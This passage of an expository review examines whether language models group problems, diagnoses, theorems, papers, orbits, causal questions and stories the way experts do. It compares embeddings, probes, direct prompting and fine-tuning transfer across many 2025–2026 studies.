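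We should also expect the last layer to represent format, because the model uses it to predict the next token, which might be a zero in a matrix or a word in an English sentence. The 100 circuits were also much alike, because a single random procedure generated them all. Content would have explained a larger share of the variance in a set of problems with more varied content.

As the four block problems showed, a model can identify the principle perfectly while giving it little weight. If the numbers for the object were 5.5 times as large as those for the principle, the principle would account for 1/(1 + 5.5²) = 3.2% of the variance between problems, the same share that the circuits account for here. A better test would be to subtract each format's average from the texts in that format and check whether versions of the same circuit then become each other's nearest neighbors.

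The separation between clusters can't explain which formats Qwen3-32B had trouble with. The model solved all the problems written as Boolean formulas, at least 92% of those in three other formats, and about 21% or fewer in four more, yet all eight formats had their own separate clusters. Some of the failures may come from the formats themselves. GPT-5-chat and Qwen3-32B both scored exactly 21.25% on the same two formats, which suggests that either both models fell back on a default answer or those formats leave out something needed to solve the problems.

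Researchers can find more structure if they don't average everything together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal state as thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. The researchers linked features in neighboring layers that rose and fell together as the model read a prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of China, this gave one group of features for China and another for capital cities.

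Switching off the China group made the model favor other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. Switching off the capital-city group made it guess answers such as "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai". When Deng and colleagues switched off the group for one country and strengthened the group for another, the model answered about the second country 96% of the time. Swapping the relation, for example from capital to language, worked 93% of the time. For changes to verbs, such as forming the past tense or finding an opposite, the success rates fell to 48% and 23%.

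These experiments bear on the circuit result, although they don't compare the model with experts. A country resembles the object in a physics problem, and a relation such as "capital of" resembles the principle, because it applies to many different things. Gemma represented the two separately and used both. Features for countries and words mostly appeared from the first layer, while features for relations were concentrated in later ones. An overall similarity score could easily miss this arrangement. However, the method might work less well for an expert's categories. The facts about countries were very familiar, and Deng and colleagues chose some groups of features because switching them off had the expected effect.

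### Diagnoses and species

In medicine, the expert reference is usually an official classification. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, used the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which gives each diagnosis a code, and a standard scheme that groups the codes into broader categories. They gave each code's written description to BioBERT, an older language model trained on biomedical articles, and clustered the resulting embeddings into as many groups as there were major disease categories.

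The clusters matched the official categories only moderately. Normalized mutual information, which, unlike the adjusted version described earlier, doesn't correct for chance, was 0.39, and the adjusted Rand index was 0.25. BioBERT did better on broad distinctions than on fine ones. A category's embedding was closer to its true parent's than to an unrelated category's 85.1% of the time at the broadest levels, but 58.6% of the time at the finest level, which Song and colleagues consider close to random. Accuracy was also lower for rarer codes.

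Song and colleagues' method, SMI, raised the mutual information to 0.77 and the Rand index to 0.56 without further training. It represents a diagnosis by adding the embeddings of all its levels in the classification. For type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, these levels run from endocrine disease through diabetes with complications to the diagnosis itself.

This improvement isn't evidence of better medical understanding, because the method builds in the same classification used to test it. Suppose we replaced all the embeddings with random lists of numbers of equal length, whose cosines with each other would be near zero. Two diagnoses that share only the broadest of five levels would then have a cosine of about 1/5 = 0.2, and two that share four levels would have a cosine of about 0.8. Similarity would follow the official hierarchy even though the random numbers contained no medical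 information.

Song and colleagues also tried to match diagnoses with the drugs that treat them. This is a harder test and gives a better idea of what SMI adds, because the hierarchy of diseases doesn't reveal those links. They used the F-score, which is high only when a method finds most of the true links and few false ones. SMI raised it from 43 to 69 for links within the disease classification and from 53 to 57 for links between diagnoses and drugs.

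Even BioBERT's score of 0.39 is hard to interpret, because the ICD doesn't follow a single principle. It groups some diseases by cause, such as infections, and others by the part of the body they affect, such as circulatory diseases. It also has codes for pregnancy and for administrative matters such as routine examinations. Tuberculosis of the lungs counts as an infectious disease, while most bacterial pneumonia counts as a respiratory disease. A model that grouped the two together would lose points, although a lung specialist might well do the same. The score measures agreement with a system for keeping records and statistics, which overlaps only partly with how physicians reason about patients.

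Biologists' classification of species is a less ambiguous standard because it rests on common descent. The directions Sakata and colleagues calculated in Llama 3.1 8B placed the dolphin correctly with the whales but wrongly among the fish, the reverse of BioBERT's pattern. One animal can't establish a trend, but this example shows that a model can get fine distinctions right and still miss the broader category that explains them. Co-occurrence could easily produce this mistake, since text about dolphins and text about fish both mention the sea.

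### Theorems in two vocabularies

Mathematicians often restate a result in the language of a neighboring field. To do this correctly, they need to know how the two fields' categories relate, especially which is broader. *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models get these relationships right.

One of their examples involves vector spaces and modules. A vector space is a collection of things, such as arrows, that we can add together and multiply by numbers. A module is more general, because its multipliers may come from a system without division, such as the whole numbers. Every vector space has a basis, a set of elements from which we can build all the others in exactly one way. If we replace "vector space" with "module", this statement becomes false. For example, a clock with two positions, on which 1 + 1 = 0, is a module over the whole numbers,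 but it has no basis because taking two steps gives the same result as taking none. A correct translation must say "every module over a field", where a field is a system that allows division. The term "vector space" already implies this condition, so nobody writes it down.

Seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, translated 45 statements in both directions between three such pairs of fields. Separate models then judged whether each translation covered the same things as the original.

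| Direction | Same scope | Wider | Narrower | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the general field | 36.5% | 60.6% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Toward the specific field | 70.7% | 0.3% | 28.3% | 0.6% |

The errors almost always went in the direction of the translation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned which terms correspond but don't carry over the conditions attached to them. Claude Opus 5 widened the fewest statements (46.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 the most (73.3%), but the differences among the seven models weren't statistically significant.

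Claude Opus 5 seems to have been more likely to keep a statement's original scope when dropping the condition would have made the statement false. In a separate set of 45 statements, it kept the scope in 6 of the 12 such cases, but in only 2 of the other 33. The wider statements are poor translations because they make a different claim from the original, even though many are true and mathematicians often generalize theorems on purpose.

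When Wang and colleagues told the same model to state every condition it needed, the number of translations that included the missing condition rose from 8 to 33 out of 37. But the model also kept redundant conditions more often, in 25 cases instead of 19. The instruction seems to have made the model state more conditions in general, with less effect on its ability to tell when one was necessary.

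The study checks translations against what the mathematics requires, so it doesn't show how often mathematicians would make the same mistakes. It also tests rewriting rather than grouping. But anyone who knows that vector spaces are a special kind of module should be able to say what makes them special, and the models often left this out.

The evidence on internal similarity in mathematics resembles that in physics. Wang and colleagues took most of their statements from MELD, a collection by Ye and colleagues that expresses each result in the vocabularies of two fields. Wang and colleagues report that Ye's group found that embeddings of these statements cluster by vocabulary instead of by result.

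### When the experts disagree with one another

Research fields rarely have an official classification, but survey writers often create one. For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 highly cited surveys of language model research, each with a diagram that sorts papers into nested categories. They gave models the titles and abstracts of the papers in each survey, about 53 on average, and asked for a classification.

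Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the published categories, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.35, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest score among the seven main models, at 0.22. Much of the difference reflects how many categories they used. The surveys used 14 on average, Claude Sonnet 5 used 16, and GPT-5.6 Sol used 28. When the researchers told the older GPT-5 to use the same number of categories as the survey, its score on 15 surveys rose from 0.13 to 0.21. People who sort physics problems also differ most in the size of their piles, so a low score here partly reflects sorting style. More reasoning raised the score for three of eight models and lowered it for five.

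An index of 0.35 is low, but two people can agree even less. For ten of the surveys, two people each built a classification from scratch under the same requirements, and the index between their classifications was only 0.23. The models averaged 0.36 against the published classifications. These figures compare different pairs of classifications, so they don't show that models organize papers better than people do. The models may also have read these well-known surveys in training. Still, the figures suggest that there is no single expert grouping of these papers for a model to match.

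People did much better than the models on a measure of how the categories fit together. For each paper, the measure compares the names of the categories above it, from broadest to narrowest, with those in the published survey. The two people averaged 54%, and scored 51% when compared with each other. The models averaged 28%, barely more than the 27.5% that a classification with no organization would get.

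The models' classifications were too shallow for this measure to be very informative about them. The published ones were nearly five levels deep on average, and the models' were between three and four. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the published classifications to the same depth, the models' scores rose to between 32% and 42%, and people still scored 13 percentage points higher. Most of the remaining gap came from the names of the categories rather than where the models put the papers. Names reflect much of an expert's understanding of a field, but two good classifications can also use different words for the same group. People can therefore describe a field in similar terms even when they disagree about which papers belong together, and a model can group the papers as people do but describe the field differently.

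### Asking a model and measuring it

Models look more like experts when researchers ask them to sort items than when researchers compare their representations of those items. GPT-5 grouped exam problems by how to solve them. But embeddings of statements about engines reflected the wording, representations of circuits mostly reflected the format, and embeddings of theorems mostly reflected the vocabulary.

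Part of this difference comes from the instructions. Kortemeyer told GPT-5 to sort by solution, whereas an embedding has to serve every question. GPT-5 is also a large reasoning model, while most of the embeddings came from much smaller or more specialized models. Because both the instructions and the models differed, we can't use the contrast to measure how far a model's answers depart from its representations.

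Explicitly asking a model to do a task doesn't guarantee that it will agree with experts either. Models were asked for both the survey classifications and the translated theorems, and both departed from the expert standard in consistent ways.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to take both measurements from one model on the same items and compare them with how experts sort those items. None of these studies does all of this. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer measured the internal states of Qwen2.5-Math but didn't ask it to sort the solutions, although it can answer questions.

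Two results come closer to testing whether a mismatch predicts failure. Llama 3.1 8B classified the dolphin correctly when asked, and Qwen3-32B solved most circuit problems in several formats, although its averaged representations of those formats had little in common. In both cases, the model's answers were better than a simple reading of its representations would suggest. But Sakata and colleagues had kept only relations that the model answered correctly, so they couldn't have found answers that were worse than its representations suggested. A model can also solve two versions of a problem without identifying them as the same problem.

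Researchers could test directly whether a model sorts physics problems by principle by using a set that pairs every object with every principle. They could have an open model sort the problems twice, first without being told how and then by method of solution, and compare both sorts with the model's representations at each layer and with sorts by physicists and students. If the model sorted by principle only when told to, its representations would probably contain the principle but give it little weight. If it failed even when told to, it more likely couldn't identify the principle at all.

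## Tests of whether models capture causal mechanism

A model can group two energy problems together because textbooks do, without representing how energy is conserved. To test whether a model represents the mechanism, researchers need cases where the mechanism and familiar associations lead to different answers. Even then, a model may answer wrongly because it does not represent the mechanism, because it represents the mechanism but does not use it, or because the task is hard for unrelated reasons.

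### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data contained only positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new solar systems, the model predicted the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

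The test they then applied, called an inductive bias probe, is a form of property induction. It works as follows:

1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine what happens next under Newton's laws.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and train the model further on 100 examples of it.
3. Have the model predict the quantity for other orbits.
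4. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities, and check whether the model tends to make similar predictions for orbits in similar states.

Many possible answers fit a hundred examples, so the researchers compared the model with an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state. The model generalized very differently from the oracle, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

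Vafa and colleagues next tested the model on a real quantity, the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

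Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but it seems more likely that its predictions followed no simple rule at all. The five samples were random draws from one model's predictions on one set of test orbits, so any simple rule in those predictions should have appeared in all five. Another of the formulas was F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)). One of the two masses belongs to a planet, and the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If the formulas use solar masses, one of these two formulas is practically a constant.

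The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but positions alone can't reveal that mass because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion does reveal the masses, and again got the wrong formula. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, and the model still failed. The missing masses therefore can't explain the whole result.

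### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much of the problem came from how the model received positions. It treated the 7,000 possible values of each coordinate as 7,000 separate words, so at the start of training two neighboring values were no more alike than two distant ones. In the trained model's input representations, the best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues say a model can't work out gravity without accurate distances. But this model predicted positions almost perfectly, so it may have stored them in a form that a linear readout misses.

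They then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the models learned to recover from small errors. These models predicted orbits well, and what they represented depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how well a linear readout recovered two kinds of quantity from their internal states.

| | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
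|---|---|---|
| Last 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

We can see why from the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve when it has a hundred past positions, but with only two it has to work out the acceleration, which means computing something close to the force. Predictions were also more accurate with the longer history, so training to predict orbits doesn't by itself favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

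The reply shows that a transformer can represent force, so the original failure isn't a general limit of transformers. However, every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulation has the same mass. In the original experiment, the suns ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and two positions don't determine the next one if the sun's mass is unknown. Liu and colleagues also measured only what their models encode, while the point of the original test was to teach models a new quantity and see how they extended it.

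It is also unclear how much a small network trained only on coordinates can tell us about general-purpose models. MIT's article about the research made this connection in its title, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, with the force labeled only as an "outcome", and asked it to predict the outcome at every position.

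In the printed example, the planet is 26.99 astronomical units from its sun (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun) when the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. At the last observation, it is 25.62 units away. The masses haven't changed, so Newton's law gives an outcome of 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99/25.62)² = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the language models' predictions were poor. These models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied or failed to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly. The small orbit model, by contrast, may never have learned anything like the law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since appeared.

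### Grouping situations by what can come next

Vafa and colleagues suspected that models trained to predict the next item in a sequence group together situations that allow the same next items. They tested this on sequences of moves along a line of five positions and in games of Othello. On the line, each move is a step left, a step right or a pause. Position 1 rules out a step left and position 5 rules out a step right, but positions 2, 3 and 4 allow every move, so a model that tracked only legal moves could treat those three as the same. In Othello, two different boards can also allow the same moves.

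The researchers gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models on 100 labeled examples and calculated two scores from their predictions:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

They rescaled both so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means perfect. The table gives results for a transformer that already made legal moves more than 99% of the time.

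| | Line of five positions | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting states | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing states with different legal moves | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Distinguishing states with the same legal moves | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The transformer and the four other types of network tested were all more likely to confuse states that allow the same moves. In a further experiment, models trained to reconstruct the Othello board often produced an incorrect board that still allowed the same legal moves as the true one.

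The evidence from the line is weaker than it looks, because positions 2, 3 and 4 not only have the same legal moves but are also close together. They are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves, so a model that simply confused nearby positions would show the same gap. The Othello results are harder to explain this way, though boards with the same legal moves may also be alike in other respects.

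The probe's scores may also be a poor guide to what a model can learn. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores did better on three new Othello tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces, but they give only the size of the correlations, not the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, but with a minus sign. For accuracy on a task about the pieces along the edges, the correlation is −0.96, so models with better probe scores did worse. One untrained network accounts for much of this correlation, but it is still negative without that network.

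Learning to predict Othello moves also improved every type of network on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces rose from 75% to 96%, even though its score for distinguishing boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

### Replacing names with symbols

Questions about smoking and cancer are a poor test of causal reasoning because a model can answer many of them from memory. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variable names with symbols such as X₁ and X₂ but kept the probabilities and causal relations the same. If a model works out its answers from the causal structure, changing the names shouldn't affect them.

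Their main source was CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about probability and causation. One question gives these figures:

| | Not assigned the drug | Assigned the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of low cholesterol | 71% | 76% |
| Chance of having a sister | 48% | 8% |

The question is then whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. We can calculate the answer if we assume that the drug affects cholesterol only through having a sister. The drug raises the chance of low cholesterol by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of having a sister by 40, so the effect of having a sister is 5/(−40), or −0.125, and the answer is no. A model could also answer no because it has learned that sisters don't affect cholesterol. Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, answered correctly with 99% confidence, but it switched to yes with 55% confidence when symbols replaced some of the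 words.

Yu and Zhou tested 14 models that answer without reasoning at length first. They added CRASS and e-CARE, two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday causes. The table shows the average accuracy of the nine largest models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. For CLadder, it covers only questions about what would happen if someone changed one of the variables (interventions).

| | Guessing | Original words | Symbols | Drop in points |
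|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 50% | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 25% | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 50% | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 |

The five smaller models lost an average of 7.6 points on the CLadder questions, so greater size didn't help much. The losses were largest on topics where people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points), but accuracy rose by 9 points on questions about water. This pattern is consistent with models relying on what they already associate with the words.

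The much larger drops on the other two sets are harder to interpret. Those questions don't come with a list of variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, which removes information that anyone would need to answer them. For example, a reader can infer that a vase broke when a hammer fell on it, but not what happened when X₁ fell on X₂. Models also changed more right answers to wrong ones when a question contained more nouns. Yu and Zhou didn't give the altered questions to people, so we don't know how much accuracy a good causal reasoner would lose.

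Even in CLadder, the replacement sometimes damaged the question. In one of the three examples Yu and Zhou print, freckles are X₃ in the data but X₂ in the question. In another, "Will drinking coffee increase the chance" becomes "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance". They argue, partly from a control experiment, that bad grammar can't explain the losses.

CLadder also contains questions about variables with made-up names. When Yu and Zhou replaced these names with symbols, the smaller models' average accuracy on questions about interventions hardly changed. They conclude that the earlier drop came from losing familiar words. But with the made-up names, one of the five models had answered no to every intervention question, another had answered yes to 92% of them, and the other three had scored close to chance. A model that is already guessing can't lose much accuracy, so the control would probably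 have given the same result even if the symbols had damaged the questions.

The models' low scores on ordinary questions are better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the lack of a gap between those scores and their scores on questions with made-up names. Both kinds of question require the same calculations, and models that got 62% of the ordinary ones right could do little more than guess.

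But this doesn't rule out usable causal structure, because the models had to answer with a single word, without working anything out. When Yu and Zhou first showed Qwen2.5-14B five solved examples, its accuracy on the questions with symbols rose to 72%, compared with 64% on the original wording without examples. It could evidently do more than its first answers suggested, although the four smaller models didn't improve in this way.

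DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, lost 3 points on CLadder, 16 on CRASS and 15 on e-CARE. Its losses were about half the large models' average on CLadder and CRASS, but only slightly below their average on e-CARE. The exact figures are uncertain because about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so Caliper doesn't cover the strongest systems of 2026.

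### The same plot or the same topic

Researchers can use stories to test whether a model matches by plot or by topic, much as Gentner and Rottman's cards contrasted mechanism with subject. The Analogical Reasoning on Narratives (ARN) benchmark uses short stories written to illustrate proverbs. Each item has a main story and two candidates, and the right candidate illustrates the same proverb as the main story. In one item, the main story is about trouble at work that ends in a reward. The wrong candidate is also about work but ends in rejection, while the right one is about a couple whose hardships end happily.

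In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of choosing between the candidates. In the first, a program broke each story into events, gave each event an embedding from a small standard model, and matched events across stories by cosine similarity. They also asked two 8-billion-parameter language models to choose. The table shows how often each method was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

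| | Right story has a similar topic | Right story has a different topic |
|---|---|---|
| Matching events by embedding | 66–67% | 20–24% |
| Asking a language model | 52–79% | 41–52% |
| Matching general descriptions of events by embedding | 62–73% | 36–47% |

When the right story had a different topic, matching by embedding did far worse than guessing, so the embeddings must have systematically rated the wrong story as more similar. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) gives a similar example, in which ordinary embeddings match a story to one about a zombie outbreak because both contain the word "zombie", although the story with the similar plot is about an outcast employee. As with the circuits written in different formats, similarity depended on the wording, but a language model might still identify the plot if asked.

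For the last row of the table, the language models first rewrote each event in general terms. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload", and some versions also added the label "struggle". This roughly doubled the score when the topics differed, but the score was still no better than chance. Removing the details made the method rely less on topic, but it still couldn't reliably recognize the plot.

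An older set of 18 stories by Dedre Gentner and colleagues controls for topic more tightly, because both candidates have the same characters and nearly the same events. In the main story, a principal takes a raise but denies one to the teachers, and an angry teacher sets fire to the principal's office. In both candidates, a sailor attacks the captain's cabin and the captain announces a vacation that the crew can't share. The announcement causes the attack only in the right candidate.

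*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT's embeddings favored the right candidate in 78% of items, compared with 85% for people. That suggests some sensitivity to causal order, but wording may have helped. In the sailor story, for instance, the word "revenge" appears in the main story and the right candidate but not in the wrong one. Item difficulty for BERT was also almost uncorrelated with item difficulty for people (−0.03).

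When asked directly, GPT-4o chose correctly 82% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 85%, about as often as people. But Inani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell in which GPT-4 scored 89% when the right answer came first and 61% when it came second. The order made no difference to people. A model that could never follow the plot wouldn't reach 89%, so GPT-4 seems to have relied on the causal structure in some cases and on the order of the answers in others.

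Comparing texts by their embeddings doesn't always do worse than asking a model directly. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments about which of two plot summaries was more like a third. In one sample item, someone loses a purse and a stranger returns it. The closer match is a story in which a stranger finds and returns a ring, and the other option is one in which the owner of a backpack finds it. An embedding model called e5 agreed with the human judgments on 66.75% of the items it was tested on, and GPT-4o-mini, when asked directly, agreed on 67% of a separate set.

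This near tie is largely due to how the researchers chose the items. They kept only items on which two language models disagreed, and report that language models did very well before this filtering. People also found the remaining items difficult. The researchers estimate that a single annotator would get about 78% of them right, so a score of 67% is not far below that.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested whether models encode analogies that are missing from their answers. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and the stories from ARN, but asked for a ranking of many candidate stories instead of a choice between two. They also trained small networks, called probes, to rank the stories from the models' internal representations. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every matching story ranks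 above all the non-matching ones.

The probes scored 0.35, slightly better than cosine similarity at 0.32. When McGovern and colleagues asked the Llama models for rankings, the rankings also scored 0.35. They placed a matching story ahead of a non-matching one no more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing. These small models therefore showed little sign of hidden knowledge about plots.

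The paper's title is based on a second task, finding parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine. The probes scored 0.93, but the Llama models scored only about 0.18 when asked. McGovern and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the models have but can't use. However, parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, and a ranking based only on distance scored 0.98. The researchers shuffled the candidates before asking the models, which hid this clue, but the probes may have recovered it from the representations. The gap could therefore reflect information that only the probes had.

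GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two much stronger models, did far better on the proverb stories. Both scored 0.82 and ranked a matching story above a non-matching one 89% of the time. The task is therefore not too hard for language models in general, and the small models probably failed because they lack the ability. The stories were public before the two stronger models came out, so both may have seen some of them in training. Their developers also don't release the models' internal representations, so the experiment can't show whether the two models represent stories with the same plot as similar or work out the match only when asked.

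## Whether a model's own grouping predicts where learning spreads

When a model learns something new about one item, its behavior on other items usually changes too. Which items are affected should depend on which ones the model treats as alike. For example, models that had learned a taxonomy of invented entities extended a new fact about one entity to its sibling. If a model's groupings differ from the ones its designers have in mind, training should have side effects they didn't expect.

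### How training on one problem changes another

Suppose the small network described earlier has to predict whether conservation of energy solves each of the four block problems, and training adjusts only its weights for the answer "energy". Training on problem A then changes its prediction for any problem j by

λ × error × (h_j · h_A)

The lesson spreads in proportion to similarity, as new facts about robins did. The table uses the similarities from the earlier block-problem example and sets λ × error to 1, so the first column lists each problem's similarity to A. In the last column, the network also learns that energy does not solve B, with an error of equal size and opposite sign.

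| | Trained on A | Trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A (incline, energy) | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| B (incline, Newton) | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| C (spring, energy) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D (spring, Newton) | 0.2 | −0.4 |

A model trained on problem A alone applies the lesson more to B, where it is wrong, than to C, where it is right, which is the mistake a novice makes. When B is added to the training as a counterexample, the model correctly applies the lesson to C and not to D, although its representations of the problems haven't changed. Where learning spreads therefore depends on the contrasts in the training data as well as on similarity.

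In a language model, training adjusts weights throughout the network, but the calculation has a similar form. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximation for how one training step on input x, with answer y, changes the log probabilities of the model's next token on another input x′:

change ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the error signal from the training example, η is the learning rate, and A converts scores into log probabilities. K measures how much a weight change that alters the model's scores for x also alters its scores for x′, so it has the same role as similarity in the simple network. K depends on how the model's outputs change with its weights, so it needn't match the cosine between two representations.

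Transfer is easier to predict in advance if K stays roughly fixed during training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) often behaves as if K stays roughly fixed, provided the task is framed as filling in a missing word.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the effect of a single step is symmetric, but real transfer often isn't. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that skills transferred unequally between tasks, and that training on classification improved a model's performance on arithmetic word problems more than the similarity of the data sets would suggest. One possible reason for the unequal transfer is that training on a task changes a model little when it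 already makes few errors on that task.

### Training on the same method or the same topic

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a shared topic or a shared method matters more for transfer between mathematics problems. It crosses two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. Invariant reasoning means finding a property that no allowed move can change. For example, if each move turns over two coins, an odd number of heads stays odd. Double counting means counting the same collection in two ways. For example, adding up how many hands each person at a party shook gives twice the number of handshakes, because each handshake is counted once for each of the two people.

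The design resembles the four block problems. If the test consists of probability problems that call for invariants, one copy of a model trains on combinatorics problems that also call for invariants, and another trains on probability problems that call for double counting. Both copies then take the test. Each of the four combinations of topic and method serves once as the test, once as the same-method training set and once as the same-topic training set. A set that was better training material overall would therefore add equally to the same-method and same-topic averages.

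An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 500 problems with worked solutions for each combination. It then solved every problem eight more times without instructions about the method. The researchers kept a problem only if three other models agreed on the method in those solutions, and used two models to check the answers. They reviewed 50 problems by hand and found no mistakes.

The researchers trained each of five small models on 450 worked solutions from one combination, with three random seeds, and then tested it on all 500 test problems. They graded only the final answer, so a model could use any method. They repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry, using 180 training problems. In this version, the methods were the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two) and complements (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them).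 The table shows the average change in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| | First experiment: same method | First experiment: same topic | Second experiment: same method | Second experiment: same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +9.9 | −6.3 | +4.0 | −11.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | +14.4 | +4.0 | +18.1 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | +17.3 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +11.5 | +2.4 | +13.1 | +1.1 |
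| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | +2.8 | +14.9 | +1.9 |

Same-method training gave better results than same-topic training for every model on every test set, 40 comparisons in all. The average advantage was 10.8 points in the first experiment and 14.3 in the second. The largest gap in the first experiment was for Qwen on combinatorics problems with invariants, where accuracy rose from 28.8% to 50.8% after same-method training but fell to 22.9% after same-topic training.

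The main experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. When Goudarzi and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the advantage of same-method over same-topic training was 11.1 points, compared with 12.0 in matching LoRA runs. This comparison excludes Mistral, which didn't train successfully when all its weights were adjusted. The advantage grew with more data, from 7.5 points with 150 training problems to 11.4 with 450. Nearly all of that growth came from same-method training, while the gain from same-topic training stayed at about two points.

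An embedding model would have predicted the opposite result. In both experiments, the test problems were worded more like the same-topic training problems than the same-method ones. The average similarity between a test problem and its nearest neighbor was 0.74 in the same-topic set and 0.71 in the same-method set in the first experiment, and 0.73 and 0.54 in the second. The test set with the largest average advantage, combinatorics with invariants, was also the only one whose nearest neighbors came more often from the same-method set. Similar wording may have helped in that case, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

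### Is this expert-like organization?

The models' learning spread within the groupings an expert would make, which is evidence against the claim that models generalize mathematics by surface topic. It is weaker evidence about how the models organize mathematics internally, because Goudarzi and colleagues measured similarity with a separate embedding model and with word overlap, not with the internal representations of the five models they trained. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model's own grouping predicted where its learning spread.

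Those measurements also cover only the problem statements, while the models trained on worked solutions. Two pigeonhole solutions may share phrases such as "in the worst case" and the same final step, even if one concerns triangles and the other remainders. A model that learned to reproduce this wording would do better on other pigeonhole problems without a general idea of the method. Comparing embeddings of the solutions might not distinguish a shared method from shared wording either. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that common measures of variety in mathematical solutions mostly track surface variation and don't reliably show whether the strategies differ.

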